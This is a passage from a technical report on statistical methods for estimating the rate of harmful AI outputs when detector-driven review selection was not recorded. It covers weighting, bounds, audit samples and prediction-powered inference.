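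For failure data, the same kind of model estimates $\bar\pi(x)$, the denominator of the pooled weight. The team does not need to know how many rules there were or when they changed. But Strehl and colleagues assume that the inputs come from the same population throughout and that the policies do not depend on the data used for evaluation. Pooled weights require the same assumptions.

The model also needs the features that drove selection. The table shows the average estimate in the two-batch example for different sets of features.

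| Features in the model | Estimated failures |
|---|---|
| None | 50,700 |
| Version 1's flag | 10,900 |
| Version 2's flag | 6,600 |
| Both flags | 2,000 |

With no features, the model gives every output the same probability, which is the same as simple pooling. Version 2's flag alone does not separate cell B from cell D, so a model using only that flag gives both a review probability of 1.15%. Each cell-B failure then counts 87 times instead of 3.92 times. The result is hardly better than assuming version 2's rule.

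The check on the summed weights can't detect this error. Because the model fits the observed review rates, its weights add up to exactly 2,000,000 with any of these feature sets.

A detector's flags depend on its input text, so a flexible enough model of that text could reconstruct both flags, but it would have to be very accurate. If the model identifies cells A and C and four-fifths of cell B, but cannot distinguish the remaining fifth of cell B from cell D, the estimate is about 2,945. This is 47% too high because about ten cell-B failures each get a weight of 97.

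Su, Mou and colleagues (2023) showed in *When is the estimated propensity score better?* that estimated probabilities from a logistic model of selection can give a lower variance than the true ones. This holds if the model is correctly specified and the sample size $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring constants, 2,000,000 outputs allow about 1,400 features, but the numerical representations that language models produce for a text often have more. In the two-batch example, estimating the probabilities for the four cells lowers the standard deviation only from 157.3 to 156.6.

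Strehl and colleagues limit the damage from badly estimated probabilities by never dividing by less than a chosen floor $\tau$. If the probabilities are accurate, the floor can only make the estimate too low. In the two-batch example with both flags, a floor of 5% would reduce the average estimate to 1,840, because each cell-D failure would count 20 times instead of 100. For a policy that picked ads at random in the advertising data, raising the floor from 1% to 5% lowered the estimated click rate from 1.54% to 1.11%.

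If the reviewed items have dates, the team can fit a separate model for each period and use own-rule weights, without assuming a constant population. It should not apply the average probabilities to one period alone, because in period 2 they would give 392 cell-C failures instead of 200 and 4 cell-B failures instead of 100.

### Selection that depends on the failure itself

Even with both flags, the model gives the right answer only if reviewers were as likely to read a failure as a harmless output with the same features. With $s=1$ for a reviewed output, Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, write this condition as

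$$P(s \mid x, y) = P(s \mid x).$$

When it holds, statisticians say that the unobserved labels are missing at random.

User reports break this condition. Suppose users report 10% of the failures in cell D and no harmless outputs, reviewers read every report, and nobody records which items came from reports. Reviewers then find about 22 failures in cell D instead of 2, but the review rate for the cell barely changes. The model with both flags now gives an estimate of 3,980 failures, almost twice the true total. Adding another feature would help only if it separated the reported failures from the rest. If the team had recorded how each item reached reviewers, it could leave out the items that came only through reports.

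Economists have methods for this kind of selection. Heckman's method, designed for linear regression, uses one equation for selection and another for the outcome, and allows their noise terms to be correlated. Greene's extension also covers yes-or-no outcomes, and Mai and colleagues adapt it to training classifiers. These methods assume that the two noise terms follow a joint normal distribution. For failures as rare as one in a thousand, the answer would depend on the far tail of that distribution, which a team cannot check without an audit sample.

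Some datasets keep the failures and discard every harmless output that reviewers read. Dhamnani, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Botcha*, face the same problem when they try to separate human visitors to a website from bots. They know that some visitors are human, for instance because they bought something, but they have no confirmed bots. In terms of failures, their starting equation is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{recorded} \mid x)}{P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{failure}, x)}.$$

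The logs and the dataset together give the numerator, but the denominator requires an assumption. A standard assumption is that every failure had the same chance $c$ of being recorded. The team can then estimate $c$ by averaging the known failures' predicted probabilities of being recorded.

In the two-batch example, this method gives an estimate of about 12,400 failures. It assumes that all failures are equally likely to be recorded, but the detectors made those chances very unequal. The estimate of $c$ also requires the features to identify failures with near certainty, but only 15% of the outputs in cell A are failures.

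Dhamnani and colleagues built two alternatives that allow the chance to vary, and tested them on network traffic after hiding most of the labels. When the known cases all came from the top tenth of a classifier's scores, their more general model reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.76 for the standard method. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. When the known cases were a random sample, the standard method was slightly better, at 0.79 against 0.77. A model can rank cases well and still give the wrong count, so these results support using the models to find more failures but not to estimate a failure rate.

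One could also let the inclusion probability depend on the label alone. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) gives the formula, which is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reviewed} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{reviewed})\,P(\text{reviewed})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

In the example, this is $0.0253 \times 0.0149/0.001$, or about 38%. But the denominator is the failure rate the team wanted to estimate, so it has to come from a random sample.

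### Bounds on the failure rate

A team unwilling to assume a model of selection can report the range of failure counts that the data allow. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the most cautious method, which fills in every unobserved value with the lowest possible number and then with the highest. In the two-batch example, the 1,970,200 outputs that nobody reviewed could all be harmless or all be failures, so the total number of failures is between 755 and 1,970,955.

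Limits on the weights narrow the range. If the team remembers that reviewers never read more than half or less than 1% of any kind of output, each failure has a weight between 2 and 100, and the 755 failures represent between 1,510 and 75,500 failures.

Without the traffic volume, the team can limit only the ratio between the largest and smallest weight. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*, describe how Peter Aronow and Donald Lee obtained bounds from such a ratio in 2013. For a failure rate, the upper bound gives every failure the largest weight and every harmless output the smallest. With $f$ failures among $n$ reviewed items and a ratio of at most $\gamma$, the range is

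$$\frac{f}{f+\gamma(n-f)} \;\le\; \text{failure rate} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma f}{\gamma f+(n-f)}.$$

With $\gamma = 50$, the rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.05% to 57%. Knowing that the team screened 2,000,000 outputs reduces the upper limit to 3.8%.

Miratrix and colleagues tighten such bounds by assuming a plausible distribution for the quantity of interest, such as a symmetric one. This works for test scores, but they note that such assumptions are harder to find for yes-or-no outcomes.

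Totals from outside the sample are more useful here. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) requires the weights to agree with known facts about the population, such as the response rate or the share of men. In the two-batch example, suppose the logs show that version 2 flagged 20,000 outputs. Reviewers read 7,060 of these and found 702 failures. The other 6,358 were harmless and must each count for at least 2 outputs, or 12,716 in total, which leaves at most 7,284 for the failures. The 53 failures that version 2 did not flag count for at most 5,300. The upper limit on total failures therefore falls from 75,500 to 12,584.

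Adding version 1's flags raises the lower limit from 1,510 to 1,706 but leaves the upper limit at 12,584. The bounds still allow for reviewers having been much less likely to read failures than harmless outputs within cells B and C. If the team assumes that the unread outputs are missing at random, meaning that reviewers were equally likely to read both kinds within each cell, the range shrinks to the single value 2,000. This assumption narrows the estimate far more than the added flags do.

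Tudball and colleagues applied their method to UK Biobank, a health study that 5.5% of invitees joined. They estimated how much staying in school to age 16 raised the chance of a higher income. When they allowed some people to be up to 100 times as likely to join as others, the effect could lie between −1.5 and 2.7, too wide a range to be useful. Adding the response rate, the share of men and assumptions about which groups were more likely to join narrowed the range to between 0.18 and 0.27. With sampling error included, the 95% interval ran from 0.003 to 0.46.

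### Using only the audit sample

If the team recorded a random audit sample, it can estimate the failure rate from that sample alone, without knowing the unrecorded rules. The audit in the two-batch example covers 1% of all outputs, or 20,000 reviews. On average, these contain 20 failures, each counting for 100. The resulting estimate of the total number of failures is unbiased, with a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{20}$, or about 447.

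This is much less precise than the 157 that pooled weights would give, because the team discards about 735 of its 755 failures. To reach 157 with random sampling alone, the team would have to review about 162,000 outputs, or 8% of all traffic. But the audit estimate doesn't depend on a detector, a threshold or any assumption about drift.

The team must be able to identify the audit items, including those the detector also flagged. If the team kept only the unflagged audit items, the estimate would leave out all failures among flagged outputs.

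When only some of the rules are missing, the team can use the audit for the periods without a recorded rule and own-rule weights for the others. If it lost period 1's rule but kept period 2's, this would give a standard deviation of about 349.

A team that never ran an audit but kept its traffic logs can still draw a random sample from the old traffic and review it now. The new labels will follow today's definition of failure, which may differ from the one reviewers used at the time. If the logs are gone, a new audit can describe only current traffic.

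### Training a predictor on unrecorded batches

The unrecorded batches can still contribute to the estimate as training data. The team trains a model $f(x)$ on them to predict whether an output is a failure, runs it on all the traffic, and uses the audit sample to correct its errors. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If $S$ is the audit sample and $\pi_i$ is the recorded probability of drawing item $i$, the estimated number of failures is

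$$\hat T = \sum_{\text{all } i} f(x_i) + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses an estimator of this form to combine language-model ratings of every item with human ratings of a random subset. Kallus and colleagues also use this form, but their correction needs the inclusion probability of every reviewed item, while this one needs only those of the audited items.

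The estimate stays unbiased however the team selected the training data, as long as those data exclude the audit items. In an extreme case, the model predicts the pool's failure rate of 2.5% for every output. Its predictions add up to about 50,700 failures. In the audit sample, it predicts 507 failures where reviewers find 20, so the correction averages $100 \times (20 - 507)$, or −48,700, and the corrected estimate is again 2,000 on average. A model this bad makes the estimate less precise than the audit alone, with a standard deviation of about 564 if the system draws each audit item independently.

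A model that explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in the labels reduces the standard deviation from 447 to about $447\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Kim calculates that with an $R^2$ of 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings alone.

Such an $R^2$ is hard to reach when failures are rare, since the $R^2$ of a model that simply flags outputs is then roughly its precision times its recall. Version 2 has a precision of 8% and a recall of 80%, so its $R^2$ is only 0.06 and the standard deviation would fall to about 432. A judge with 85% precision and 85% recall would reduce the standard deviation to about 236, but to be that precise it could wrongly flag only about 15 in every 100,000 harmless outputs. The 735 failures outside the audit would be most useful for training or prompting a judge of that quality.

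The audit has to be large enough to catch the judge's mistakes. An audit that contains 20 failures on average may include only two or three that the judge missed, and each of those adds nearly 100 to the estimate. If it includes none, both the estimate and its apparent error will be too small.

### The minimum record

Own-rule weighting needs less information than the other methods. It requires little more than each reviewed item's inclusion probability, which the system should store when it draws the item.

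| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Inclusion probability of each reviewed item | Own-rule weights |
| Every route by which an item reached reviewers, including the random audit | An audit-only estimate, and the removal of items that came only from user reports |
| Reviewed outputs that were harmless | Failure rates without a traffic count, and a check that the weights add up |
| Dates, threshold, sampling rates, caps and filters of each rule | Pooled weights |
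| Number of outputs screened under each rule | Pooled weights and failure rates |
| A working copy of each detector version, with its prompt and settings | Pooled weights and rescans of old traffic |
| The text and context that the detector read, with the label and the definition of failure in force | Rescoring and relabelling |

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that users of another company's detector store the query date, the threshold and, if the provider states it, the version. They also ask researchers who use a language model as a toxicity judge to disclose its parameters and system prompt.

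Even with these records, customers of such a service usually cannot compute pooled weights after the provider replaces a version. They have to rely on the inclusion probabilities stored at the time, which would be 29,800 numbers for the two-batch team.
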